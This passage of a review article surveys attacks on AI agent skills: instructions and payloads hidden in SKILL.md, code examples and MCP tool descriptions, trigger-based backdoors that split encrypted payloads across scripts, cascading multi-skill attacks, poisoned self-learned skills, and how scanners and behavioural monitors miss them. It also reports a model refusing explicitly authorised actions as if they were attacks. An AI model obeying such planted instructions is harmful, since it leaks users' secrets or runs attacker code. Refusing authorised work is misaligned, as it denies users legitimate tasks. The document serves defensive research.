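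The wording around the script accounts for much of the effect. Automatic rewriting raised the average success rate across the four models from 32.3% to 69.1%, with the same clean skills and malicious scripts as *Skill-Inject*. On GLM-4.7, the rate fell from 97.2% to 80.5% without the feedback, and to 78.8% without the rule that the instruction comes first in the file.

Jia and colleagues also report that malicious commands written directly into SKILL.md never succeeded on any model. This seems to contradict *Skill-Inject*, where agents carried out about half of the direct instructions. One possible reason is that Jia and colleagues define success as running the helper script. The direct attack has no helper script, so on a literal reading of that definition it could only score zero. Wording probably matters too, because the "obvious" instructions in *Skill-Inject* have obvious effects but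 are not always phrased obviously. One presents a ransomware attack as an encryption procedure for data security.

### Payloads in code examples

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested an attack that gives the agent no malicious instructions. Coding agents treat the examples in a skill's documentation as patterns to copy, so an attacker can put harmful code in a working example or a harmful setting in a configuration template. The agent reproduces it while doing an ordinary task, then runs the code it has written. Qu and colleagues count this documentation as metadata, though most of it is in the body of SKILL.md.

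A study from April 2026 used a language model to expand 81 handwritten malicious skills into 1,070, covering 15 categories of harm. In each run, the agent received a standard request to process a file using the skill, so the experiment assumed that the skill was already loaded. The study reports an execution rate, which is the share of runs in which the payload ran, and a bypass rate, which also includes runs in which the agent wrote the malicious code but didn't execute it.

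| Agent | Model | Execution rate | Bypass rate | Runs ending in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% |
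| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% |

The paper's summary compares bypass rates of 11.6% to 33.5% with a rate of 0% for explicit malicious instructions, which makes the method look more effective than it was. The 0% is an execution rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. In the same setup, the hidden examples had an execution rate of 2.3% (25 of 1,070 runs), so hiding the payload helped only slightly.

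Other figures in the table are probably too low because Qu and colleagues count runs that ended in technical errors, such as timeouts, as failed attacks. In two of the combinations, most runs ended this way. Among the runs without such errors, MiniMax-M2.5 executed the payload 72% of the time in OpenHands, and GPT-5.4 did so about 10% of the time in Codex. These percentages would also be misleading if the errors occurred mainly with certain kinds of skill.

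The software around the model greatly affected how many payloads were executed. Claude Code reviews permissions and restricts which folders an agent can use, while OpenHands relies on the model's own judgement. GLM-4.7 executed 26 payloads in Claude Code and 290 in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues conclude that such protections are nearly redundant for a model with strong safety training, because Sonnet 4.6 executed only five payloads in OpenHands that it had refused in Claude Code. However, Sonnet's total executions also rose, from 25 in Claude Code to 115 in OpenHands. By subtraction, in at least 78 of those 115 cases Sonnet had written the malicious code in Claude Code but not run it. Claude Code's protections may well have prevented the harm in those cases after Sonnet did not refuse. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show which feature was responsible.

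Payloads that looked like routine setup worked best. Only one of the 1,070 skills had a payload that all three models executed in Claude Code. That payload changed a configuration file so that Python's package installer would also fetch software from a server the attacker controlled. The changed file remains after the session ends, and the harm comes when the user later installs something.

### What warnings and screening achieve

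The warnings in *Skill-Inject* reduced the average success rate of contextual attacks from 42.5% to 30.3% across the 11 models with published figures. GPT-5.2's rate fell by more than three-quarters, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose slightly. The wording of the warnings may have limited their effect. One printed example forbids transfers to "unapproved destinations", but the malicious skill calls its server "our central server", so the agent had to work out that the policy applied.

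Schmotz and colleagues also tested a policy that explicitly authorised the requested action, which made obeying the correct behaviour. Opus 4.5 carried out the instruction in only 1.4% of cases, compared with 26.6% without any policy. In published examples, it described the authorisation as part of an attack. A model that resists malicious skills can therefore also fail to carry out legitimate instructions, such as backing up an organisation's files at its request.

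Jia and colleagues tried a more specific instruction that told the agent to read every script before running it and to refuse if it found anything harmful. On GLM-4.7, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 48.3%. The rate for data theft fell from 98% to 10%, but unauthorised changes to files still succeeded in 77% of cases. GLM-4.7 was the most susceptible of the four main models, so the instruction might work better on a more cautious model.

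After Qu and colleagues reported their findings, the OpenHands developers added a warning that content from a code repository is untrusted. The agent then refused all three payloads it had previously run, though three cases are too few to estimate a refusal rate.

Screening skills before an agent loads them had mixed results. *Skill-Inject* asked seven language models whether they would recommend each skill. The models missed 4% to 35% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% to 12% of the harmless ones. Four purpose-built scanners missed 35% to 47% of *SkillJect*'s optimised malicious skills. The two tests used different skills, so the figures do not show that general-purpose models make better detectors.

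### Newer models and stronger attacks

The revised version of *SkillJect* includes a test of more recent models on 30 of the 100 skills. The attack succeeded in 95.8% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-flash, 92.4% with GLM-5.1, 90.2% with MiniMax-M2.7 and 74.3% with MiMo-V2.7. The rates were much lower for GPT-5.4 (28.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (29.2%). GLM-5.1 did little better than GLM-4.7, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the two lowest rates may not apply to the agents people use in late 2026.

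Attacks have improved as well. *SkillSecurer* (2026), a September paper on detecting and repairing vulnerable skills, cites an attack, POISE, that succeeded 89% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.2 on 25 tasks from *Skill-Inject*. *Skill-Inject*'s own text instructions had succeeded against GPT-5.2 only 18% to 30% of the time. The 25 tasks may have been easier to attack than the full set, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the earlier rates reflected weak attacks as much as a robust model.

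*Surviving the Router* (October 2026) tests CORSA, an attack that has to get a skill to the top of the search results and then get the agent to run its payload. Most studies cover only one of these steps. Wen and colleagues studied selection, while *SkillJect* and Qu and colleagues assumed the skill had already been selected. CORSA outperformed *SkillJect* at both steps, even after the researchers added 780 competing skills on similar topics.

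*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), another October study, found that malicious code was the most effective route overall, but GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 were most vulnerable to malicious instructions. A model that checks code carefully may still follow malicious instructions written in prose.

### Whether a description alone can carry an order

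The attacks above rely mainly on the body of SKILL.md or on files the agent opens later. A skill's description is in the system prompt from the start, so a malicious instruction there could affect every session, even those in which the user never needs the skill. Few experiments have tested this directly on skills.

The 2025 demonstration reports in one sentence that the attack worked equally well whether the malicious text was in the skill's description or its body. The task was to edit a presentation, which already called for the skill. The result suggests that an agent will follow an instruction in the description of a skill it is using, but it does not show whether the agent would follow the same instruction during an unrelated task.

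*Skill-Inject* gives numbers, but for a different question. The researchers added one malicious sentence to the description while keeping the malicious instruction in the body. The table shows the average share of contextual instructions that GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Opus 4.5 carried out:

| Policy in the system prompt | Body only | Body and description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
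| Warning | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Authorisation | 43.1% | 50.1% |

Warned agents that saw the extra sentence obeyed almost as often as unwarned agents that saw only the body, so the sentence cancelled most of the warning's benefit. The average gain is 10.6 points in the paper's text but 14.1 in its table. The table is probably more reliable, since its body-only figures for two of the three policies match the averages of the separately published results for each model.

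The body carried the payload in every case, so the experiment shows that a description can strengthen an attack, but not that it can replace the body. A decisive test, which neither study reports, would put the malicious instruction only in the description of an installed skill, give the agent tasks unrelated to the skill, and compare its actions with those of an agent that has a clean copy installed.

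### Malicious tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

The closest related evidence comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a server offers tools to an agent. The server supplies each tool's name, description and parameters (the values the model must fill in to use it). The model reads all of this before it calls any tool.

In a tool poisoning attack, a malicious server puts instructions in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark built on real MCP servers, distinguishes this from ordinary prompt injection through a tool's output, such as a poisoned customer review, which affects the agent only after it has called the tool. A poisoned description affects the agent's reasoning before the call, typically by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step in using the tool.

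According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, a malicious tool description might make the model prefer the attacker's tool, get it to ignore safety rules, or plant malicious values in the parameters of a call. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes four increasingly sophisticated attacks for testing the defences of MCP clients, the programs that connect a model to MCP servers. The simplest uses a tool's description to get the agent to read a private configuration file before using the tool.

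A model receives skill and tool descriptions before it chooses what to use, so a description can influence an agent that never uses that skill or tool.

Skill descriptions are less like MCP tool descriptions in how they can cause harm. A malicious MCP tool's description can steal data just by getting the model to fill in an extra field, because calling the tool sends its parameters straight to the attacker's server. A skill's description has no parameters or server behind it, so a malicious instruction there would have to get the agent to run a command or open a connection with its other tools, which the user or the agent's software might block.

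People may also be more likely to notice a malicious skill description than a malicious MCP tool description. *MCP-38* notes that the interface a person sees may not show the instructions in a tool's description, whereas a registry such as ClawHub lets anyone read SKILL.md before installing it. The 1,024-character limit also leaves less room for a long pretext, though a single instruction fits. But a skill's description goes into the system prompt, and models generally learn to give that text more authority than material from tools. An attack success rate measured on MCP tools could therefore be too high or too low for skills.

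### Selection claims, orders and permission requests

*MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, divides malicious content into metadata that biases skill selection, instructions that hijack the agent, and code in scripts. These categories fit most of the experiments, but the metadata in a skill's header can do more than bias selection.

A description written only to get a skill selected can be entirely accurate, as with the metadata that Wen and colleagues optimised. To make the agent do something malicious as well, an attacker has to add an instruction that an honest description doesn't need, such as to run a script or read a file unrelated to the user's request. Reviewers can look for such instructions, although they may be phrased as normal requirements of the skill.

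Other header fields take effect without persuading the model. For example, `allowed-tools` can let the listed tools run without confirmation. According to *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), Claude Code also has a header field that stops the model from invoking a skill on its own initiative. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) treats the permissions a skill requests as separate from the text that describes it. The success rates above measure how models respond to text, so they don't show how much harm such fields could do, which depends on whether the agent's software applies them.

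Permissions and instructions can also reinforce each other. In the 2025 demonstration, the upload went through because the user had turned off further confirmation requests while editing. A header field that approved the same commands in advance could remove that safeguard without the user choosing to, but none of the four main studies tested this combination.

The agent's software may carry out a skill's installation steps automatically, or the model may read them as instructions and run the commands itself. A person may also follow them. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, on a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked both developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps.

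## Experiments on skills with hidden triggers

Most of the payloads described so far run whenever an agent uses the skill, so a user who first tries the skill on a test file has some chance of noticing. A backdoored skill passes that test because its payload runs only when a trigger is present. Researchers have built working backdoors in a skill's scripts, in its text and in a small model packaged with it. With most of the models they tested, the payload usually ran when the trigger was present, but the researchers always supplied the trigger themselves.

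### The trigger test

*SkillTrojan* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill backdoor through a trigger test, Trig(q), which returns 0 or 1 for a user's request q. If it returns 0, the backdoored skill should behave as a version without the backdoor would. If it returns 1, the skill should do its normal work and also run the payload. An attack that fires on every request, such as *SkillJect*, is the special case in which the test always returns 1.

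The definition makes two demands, and each has its own measure:

clean accuracy = Pr[task done correctly | Trig(q) = 0]

attack success rate = Pr[payload runs | Trig(q) = 1]

A study has to report both attack success rate and clean accuracy because either is easy to perfect alone. A skill that always ran its payload would have an attack success rate of 100%, though its users would soon find out, and a skill with no payload could have excellent clean accuracy.

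Clean accuracy and attack success rate can together miss a backdoor that fires without its trigger, because the payload can run in the background while the agent answers correctly. *ElasticBack* (Sui, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a misfire rate, Pr[payload runs | Trig(q) = 0], the probability that the payload runs on a request without the trigger. For comparison, the paper tests an always-on instruction modelled on *SkillJect*. Its payload ran in 81% of requests with a trigger and 81% of those without one, yet clean accuracy fell by only 8 points on average, so it would have looked like a fairly good backdoor on accuracy and attack success alone.

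Both studies measure accuracy only on requests without the trigger, so neither measures whether a user still gets a correct answer while the payload runs. That claim is based on the design of the attacks.

### A payload spread over several scripts

SkillTrojan, the attack built by Feng and colleagues, encrypts its payload and divides it among several of a skill's scripts, each of which still does its advertised job. In the paper's example, a skill for querying a medical database has separate scripts to examine the database, build the query, format the result and check the answer. When a request contains the trigger, some of these scripts also output a fragment of the payload. The checking script assembles the fragments and runs the result, so no script has to contain the whole payload in readable form. The attack also changes SKILL.md so that the agent is more likely to run the full sequence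 when the trigger is present.

In the main test, agents answered questions about patients' records by writing and running database queries, and a language model judged the answers. The first three columns of figures show accuracy on requests without the trigger:

| Model | No skills | Honest skills | Backdoored skills | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | not reported | 89.3% | 97.2% |
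| Qwen3-Max | 82.7% | not reported | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 76.0% | 85.5% | 81.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71.5% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 64.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | not reported | 90.7% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | not reported | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | not reported | 68.5% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 53.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 26.7% |

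The paper's summary gives the GPT-5.2 result, which is far from typical. The next highest success rate is 74.7%, and the average over the nine models is about 64%. Feng and colleagues suggest that capable models are more vulnerable because they complete long sequences of scripts more reliably, and the payload cannot run if a fragment is missing. That may be part of the explanation, but Sonnet 4.5 had the highest clean accuracy and ran the payload in only 64% of triggered requests.

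GPT-5.2's clean accuracy of 89.3% with the backdoored skills is 16 points higher than its accuracy without any skills. The skills are useful in themselves, so measuring the backdoor's effect on accuracy requires a comparison with versions of the same skills without the backdoor. Feng and colleagues made that comparison for four open-weight models and found that accuracy was 1.9 to 6.0 points lower with the backdoored versions. A user who had no clean copy to compare would hardly notice a loss of that size. The loss for GPT-5.2 is unknown.

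The attack also worked on other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the payload ran in 92.8% of triggered tasks with GPT-5.2 and in about 65% with two other models. On another coding benchmark, Feng and colleagues tested five models in four agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. Each model's success rate varied by less than 6 percentage points between programs. By contrast, in experiments by Qu and colleagues, GLM-4.7 executed 11 times as many payloads in OpenHands as in Claude Code. One possible reason is that SkillTrojan's payload runs inside a script that the agent has already decided to run, so the surrounding software has no separate command to check.

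Feng and colleagues report that SkillTrojan usually beat five older attacks, the best of which reached a 58.3% success rate with GPT-5.2. The comparison favours SkillTrojan, because the older attacks counted as successful only if the model chose to call a separate tool that held the payload.

As a defence, the researchers asked two small "guard" models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, to label about 500 skills as safe or unsafe. The models labelled 98.2% and 99.4% of the backdoored skills as safe, almost the same rates as for skills without backdoors. They caught about 97% of the backdoored skills when the payload was neither encrypted nor divided, so they were reacting to visible malicious content. The researchers did not test any scanner built specifically for skills. A simple search for encoded text flagged 78% of the scripts' outputs under one encryption scheme and 21% under another. Triggered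 runs needed slightly more script calls than ordinary ones, though the number stayed within the usual range for difficult questions.

### A conditional rule in the skill's text

In ElasticBack, Sui and colleagues insert a rule into SKILL.md that tells the agent to run a bundled script if the request mentions a certain kind of operation, and otherwise to carry on as usual. The script contains the payload and has a harmless-looking name. The agent's language model, rather than code, checks whether a request matches the rule, so the agent can miss a request that does match or run the script on one that doesn't.

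To reduce such errors, the attack program builds the rule around words that fit the payload's cover story but rarely occur in the skill's subject. It then keeps the rule fixed and searches for a trigger phrase by recombining and altering candidates over several generations, keeping those that set off the payload reliably and read naturally. The program tests candidates on a model the attacker runs, by default GLM-5.2, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's model.

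Sui and colleagues ran the attack in Claude Code with four models. They used 50 ClawHub skills for each of three kinds of payload, which leak secrets, run unauthorised code or alter the skill's results. Averaged over the three kinds, the results were:

| Model | Attack success | Misfires | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 97.3% | 1.3% | 0.7 points |
| MiniMax-M3 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 1.3 points |
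| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% | 0.7% | 0.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 22.7% | 8.7 points |

The paper's overall averages, 89% success and 6% misfires, don't represent any of these models well. On Sonnet 4.6, the payload ran in more than a fifth of ordinary requests, so the backdoor was poorly hidden on that model.

The attack's lower success rate on Sonnet does not show that the model detected it. Sonnet ran unauthorised code in only 10% of triggered requests when an always-on instruction told it to, but in 74% under ElasticBack's conditional rule and 84% under a simpler handwritten condition. The pattern was similar for payloads that altered results, but not for those that leaked secrets, because Sonnet always ran these when the instruction was unconditional. A condition can apparently make the same action look more legitimate to a model, although the study wasn't designed to find out why.

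Each skill received one triggered and one ordinary request, so every rate for a single payload and model comes from 50 runs. Zero misfires in 50 runs is compatible with a true misfire rate of almost 6% at 95% confidence. A further test suggests that misfires are more common in varied use. When Sui and colleagues kept the poisoned skills unchanged and gave GLM-5.2 twenty other tasks for each one, the success rate fell from 96–98% to 77–83%, and the misfire rate rose from at most 2% to 12–16%. These figures are a better guide to how a published skill would behave.

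The same test casts doubt on one of the defence results. Sui and colleagues tried behavioural monitoring, which runs a skill on ordinary requests and flags it if the payload fires. With GLM-5.2, the monitor missed 100%, 98% and 98% of the backdoors, depending on the payload. These miss rates are 100% minus the misfire rates on the original task, which were 0%, 2% and 2%. A monitor that tried each skill on several different tasks would probably catch many more backdoors, since about one such run in seven would set off the payload by accident.

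The other two defences examined the text. Perplexity screening, which flags wording to which a language model assigns a low probability, missed 82% to 86% of the attacks. A language model that reviewed SKILL.md for hidden instructions missed 54% of the skills that ran unauthorised code and 74% to 78% of the others. Sui and colleagues do not give false-alarm rates for either method, so it is unclear whether a registry could use them.

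The ElasticBack paper calls its attack the first conditional backdoor that needs only a single skill and no specially trained model, arguing that SkillTrojan spreads its payload over several skills. However, the example in the SkillTrojan paper is one folder with several scripts. The clearer difference is that SkillTrojan's scripts check for the trigger in code, while ElasticBack relies on the victim's model to recognize it.

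### A trigger inside a bundled model

Some skills include a small model, for example to sort inputs into categories. In *BADSKILL*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) used such a model to hide the check for the trigger from anyone who reads the skill's text and code.

The skill converts a user's request into named settings, such as the length and format of the output. The bundled model then scores these settings. If the score is below a set threshold, the skill does its advertised job; otherwise, it runs a branch that carries out the payload.

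The trigger is a combination of settings, each of which looks ordinary. If x₁ to xₘ are the relevant settings and v₁ to vₘ are the values the attacker has picked, the intended test is

Trig(x) = 1[x₁ = v₁] · 1[x₂ = v₂] · … · 1[xₘ = vₘ],

where each factor is 1 if the setting has the chosen value and 0 if it does not. The product is 1 only when every setting matches. An ordinary line of code could check this exactly, but anyone could read it. Tie and colleagues instead trained the bundled model on normal requests, triggered requests and near misses in which one setting was wrong, so that it learned to respond only to the full combination.

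The researchers built backdoored versions of eight skills and added five control skills without a trigger. They tried eight open models with 0.5 to 7.1 billion parameters as the bundled model. Average attack success was between 97.5% and 99.5% for every model. Combinations of two or three settings worked best. Adding typing errors to 10% of the text lowered success with the smallest model from 98.9% to 80.7%.

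These rates are higher and more uniform than those of SkillTrojan and ElasticBack because they measure an easier task. They show how accurately a classifier recognises a pattern that the attacker trained it to recognise, and the agent's language model plays no part in deciding whether to run the payload. Only 48 of the 396 triggered test requests came from a set with wordings absent from the training data.

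The study's "benign accuracy" is the share of requests without the trigger that the model sends to the benign branch, which is 100% minus the misfire rate. Unlike clean accuracy in the usual sense, it doesn't measure whether the skill then does the job properly. It fell by at most 4.2 points for the skills in the main results. The test contained 571 requests without the trigger, but only 16 were labelled near misses, where mistakes are most likely. A model that got all 16 wrong and everything else right would still score 97.2%.

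Tie and colleagues emphasise that the attack reached 91.7% success with only 3% triggered examples in the training data. A low share matters when an attacker has to slip examples into someone else's data unnoticed, but here the attacker trains the model and can use as many triggered examples as necessary.

The researchers worked in a simulated environment based on OpenClaw, used a harmless payload that wrote a marker file, and tested no defences. Their design hides when the payload will run, but the skill must still contain the payload's code, which an inspector might find. The smallest model is also 1.9 GB, which is large for a skill that tidies notes or converts units. Detecting the trigger from the model's weights could be much harder. Theorists have proved that detection is infeasible for some model backdoors, though Tie and colleagues do not claim this for theirs.

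### How the trigger reaches the agent

A publisher cannot normally write the victim's requests, so each of these attacks needs another way to deliver its trigger. None of the three studies measured how often such delivery would work.

Feng and colleagues inserted a trigger phrase into a fifth of the test requests. Once the skill is installed, their attacker can influence the agent only through the requests it receives. This setup is plausible for an agent that serves strangers, such as a customer-service assistant, because the attacker can type the phrase. It is harder to see how the phrase would get into the requests of someone who uses a coding agent alone on a laptop.

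Sui and colleagues assume that the trigger reaches the agent through material the skill controls, such as example prompts that users copy or text returned by a tool. In the experiment, however, the request already contained the trigger phrase. The results therefore don't show how many users would copy an example, or whether the agent would respond to the same phrase in a tool's output. Example prompts are also risky for the attacker because a reviewer who tried them would set off the payload.

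With BadSkill, users unknowingly supply the trigger when they choose a certain combination of settings. The attacker needs no further contact with the victim, but can't control who the victim is or when the payload runs. Some of the combinations in the study include odd values that few people would choose unless the skill's documentation recommended them. A more popular combination would reach more victims, but testers would also be more likely to trigger it by chance.

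### Harm that appears only when skills are combined

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu et al., 2026) studies attacks triggered by the presence of other skills instead of a phrase. Each skill contains a small change that seems reasonable on its own, but the changes cause harm when the skills are used together.

One of the paper's examples is a set of skills that helps a doctor review prescriptions. One skill plays down medicines that the patient has recently stopped taking. Another lowers the severity rating of drug interactions involving those medicines, and a summarising skill leaves out low-priority alerts. Each change has a plausible clinical reason, but together they remove a serious warning before the doctor sees it. Each skill's output enters the agent's context window, where the model reads it when it runs the next skill, so the skills do not need to communicate secretly.

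Zhu and colleagues call this a skill cascading attack and define it by three conditions:

- Every altered skill passes a security scanner on its own.
- Together, the skills cause harm on some realistic request. Formally, a harm score between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold τ.
- Undoing any one of the changes brings the harm score down to a level ε far below τ.

Zhu and colleagues built the SkillCascade system, in which five language-model agents invent a scenario, alter real skills from ClawHub, submit each skill to a scanner, write a user request and judge the outcome. The resulting benchmark has 213 cases in ten fields, averaging 3.25 skills each. They ran the cases in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, with eight models in each. The attacks had an average success rate of 89.4%, ranging from 76.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% with Qwen 3 72B.

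The benchmark includes only cases that had already worked in a trial run, so this average measures how often known successes work again with other agents and models. It does not measure how often an attempt to build such an attack would succeed. When an agent failed to use one of the intended skills during construction, the system could write a new test case with a different user request. The final requests therefore tend to make agents use all the altered skills.

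To check that the harm came from the combination, the researchers took cases with three skills and restored one or two of the skills to their original versions. Restoring one skill reduced the success rate to between 13% and 18%, and restoring two reduced it to below 10%. Most of the harm therefore depended on the combination, but some cases do not meet the strict definition, under which undoing a single change should practically eliminate the harm.

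Scanners that examined one skill at a time approved 87% to 94% of the altered skills and 91% to 97% of the originals. The altered skills passed so often partly because the system that constructed them revised any skill its own scanner flagged. A more telling test used three scanners that examined all the skills in a case together. They approved about 82% to 83% of the altered sets and 83% to 88% of the original ones, so they could barely distinguish the two. Four monitors that watched the agent as it worked missed 82.5% to 91.8% of the attacks.

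Zhu and colleagues had more success with a scanner designed for this problem. It prompts a language model to state what each skill does and under what conditions, work out what the skills would do in sequence, and construct a situation where the result would be unsafe. This cut the approval rate by more than 30 percentage points for attacks that pass a distortion from one skill to the next, as in the prescription example. It helped less when the skills contributed separate pieces that became harmful only in the final output.

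The attack works only if all the altered skills are on the same agent. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how often several skills from one attacker end up on the same machine, but they argue that this could happen easily if one vendor sold them as a suite, which a user would approve in a single step. If the skills competed separately for selection, the attack would be much less reliable. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents picked single altered skills in an average of 74% of cases. At that rate, an agent would pick all three in only about 41% of cases if the choices were independent.

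### Harmful skills that an agent learns by itself

Some agents write their own skills. They keep records of completed tasks, and a program condenses the successful ones into general instructions for later use. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who influences this process can get an agent to write a harmful skill without editing the skill or falsifying any record.

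The attack exploits habits that work in some situations and fail in others. For example, an agent judging whether two sentences mean the same thing might answer yes whenever they contain the same words. This is often right, but not for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The attacker selects successful records in which such a habit helped and attaches notes, written by a language model, that credit the habit for the success. The records cover several types of task, so the habit looks generally useful. The learning program then tends to record the habit as a rule without specifying when it works.

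In the paper's notation, p* is the habit and Γ* is the set of situations where it is valid. The attack succeeds if the new skill contains p* and applies it in at least one situation outside Γ*.

Zhang and colleagues tested two systems that learn skills from experience, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, both with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (the HANS benchmark), recognise paraphrases (PAWS) and write data-analysis code (DS1000). They counted an attack as successful on a question if the agent would otherwise have answered correctly but gave a wrong answer that showed signs of the target habit.

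| System | Task | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | HANS | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| AutoSkill | PAWS | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% |
| AutoSkill | DS1000 | 53.6% | 44.0% | 30.6% |
| Trace2Skill | HANS | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.0% |
| Trace2Skill | PAWS | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% |
| Trace2Skill | DS1000 | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

These skills are not backdoors by the definition given earlier, because they have no trigger and do not stay dormant. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell in all six settings. In the setting with the highest attack success, the agent answered 3.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly, when guessing would give about half, so anyone who checked a few answers would see that something was wrong. The smaller losses on DS1000 would be easier to overlook.

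The attacker's notes matter more than the paper's emphasis on successful experience suggests. In AutoSkill, accuracy on HANS returned to 96% when Zhang and colleagues removed the notes, and also when they kept the notes but dropped the step that organises records across different types of task. Successful records containing the habit did no damage on their own in that test. The attacker also selected all the records, up to 15, from which the system formed the poisoned skill, so the main tests don't show what would happen if those records were mixed with many ordinary ones.

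Two earlier attacks, SkillJack and PoisonedEvolution, put the unwanted behaviour into the records. SkillJack is closer to a true backdoor, since it aims to plant a hidden behaviour that survives deletion of the original record. In a pilot by Zhang and colleagues, the two attacks produced a complete target behaviour in only 3 of 36 attempts, mostly because the learning systems rejected the records. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where PoisonedEvolution reached 93.6% attack success on PAWS with Trace2Skill, although it had failed in all nine pilot attempts on that system.

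Poisoning an agent's experience requires different access from publishing a malicious package. The attacker must be able to choose and annotate the records the agent learns from, but does not have to get a skill found and installed. An attacker might have this access where many users contribute to a shared store of experience. Because nobody uploads the skill to a registry, the registry's checks do not apply, and provenance records would correctly name the agent as the skill's author.

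An attacker can also do less with SkillPoison than with a malicious package, which can contain any code. SkillPoison can only spread a bad habit among agents that learn from the affected records. If the owner of such an agent later published the skill it had learned, other users would receive a harmful skill from an honest publisher.

### What the laboratory designs leave open

For a published backdoor to do harm on a given request, several things have to happen in turn. The probability can be written as

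Pr(harm) = Pr(installed) × Pr(used | installed) × Pr(trigger | used) × Pr(payload runs | trigger).

SkillTrojan, ElasticBack and BadSkill estimate only the last factor. Like most of the experiments on obedience, they start with the skill already in use, and the researchers also insert the trigger themselves. An attack with a higher success rate is therefore not necessarily more dangerous. A payload that ran in half of triggered requests would do more harm than one that ran in 97% if its trigger came up ten times as often. An attacker who wants one particular victim might still prefer the rarer trigger, because the skill would behave normally for everyone else.

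Even the evidence for the last factor comes from only a few kinds of task. SkillTrojan's main results come from a single kind of database question, and BadSkill's come from short, simulated office chores. ElasticBack covers a wider range of skills and is the only one of the three to keep each poisoned skill fixed while changing the task. Its success rate fell and its misfire rate rose, which suggests that the other attacks may also be less precise in everyday use.

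A more realistic experiment would put a skill with a harmless payload among thousands of others and give agents a long series of requests from real users. Researchers could then count how often the agents chose the skill, how often the trigger occurred naturally, and how often the payload ran when it should have stayed dormant.

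## Surveys of public registries

Several teams have scanned public registries to measure how common malicious skills are, which laboratory experiments do not show. They report shares from 0.16% to 46.8%, and most of the gap comes from differences in what they counted. The lowest figure covers skills that two reviewers judged to be deliberate attacks, while the highest covers every skill that a registry's own scanners flagged.

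A scanner can flag a skill for different reasons. The author may have intended an attack, such as sending users' passwords to an outside server. The author may also have been careless, for example by relying on an outdated code library with a known flaw that others could exploit. Or the skill may need a sensitive function to do its job. For example, a skill that posts messages to a company's chat has to read an access token, which a scanner may confuse with an attempt to steal the token.

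### Alarms from the registries' own scanners

In March 2026, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues gathered the registries' published scan results (*Context Matters*, 2026). The scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Yang, Ying and colleagues later crawled 85,130 skills on ClawHub (*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 2026). SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that the registry uses, recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills it had examined.

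If these rates reflected real attacks, different scanners should mostly flag the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues tested 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh registry with five scanners, three of the registry's and two they ran themselves. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but 6,032 of these were flagged by only one. All five flagged 33 skills, or 0.12% of the total.

GPT-5.3, one of the scanners in the study, flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged and 27% of all the Skills.sh skills it examined. The two scanners may therefore have agreed little more often than chance would predict, although the percentages come from different sets of skills. Low agreement does not prove that the alarms are false, because scanners may look for different problems, but it does mean that a single flag is weak evidence of an attack.

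Counting by repository inflates the figures further. Scanners flagged 19.3% of the skills on Skills.sh, but 45.9% of the GitHub repositories behind them contained at least one flagged skill. A repository with many skills is more likely to contain a flagged one, even if all of them are harmless.

### Surveys of vulnerable skills

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. They collected the skills in December 2025 from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and removed duplicates, very short skills and skills not in English.

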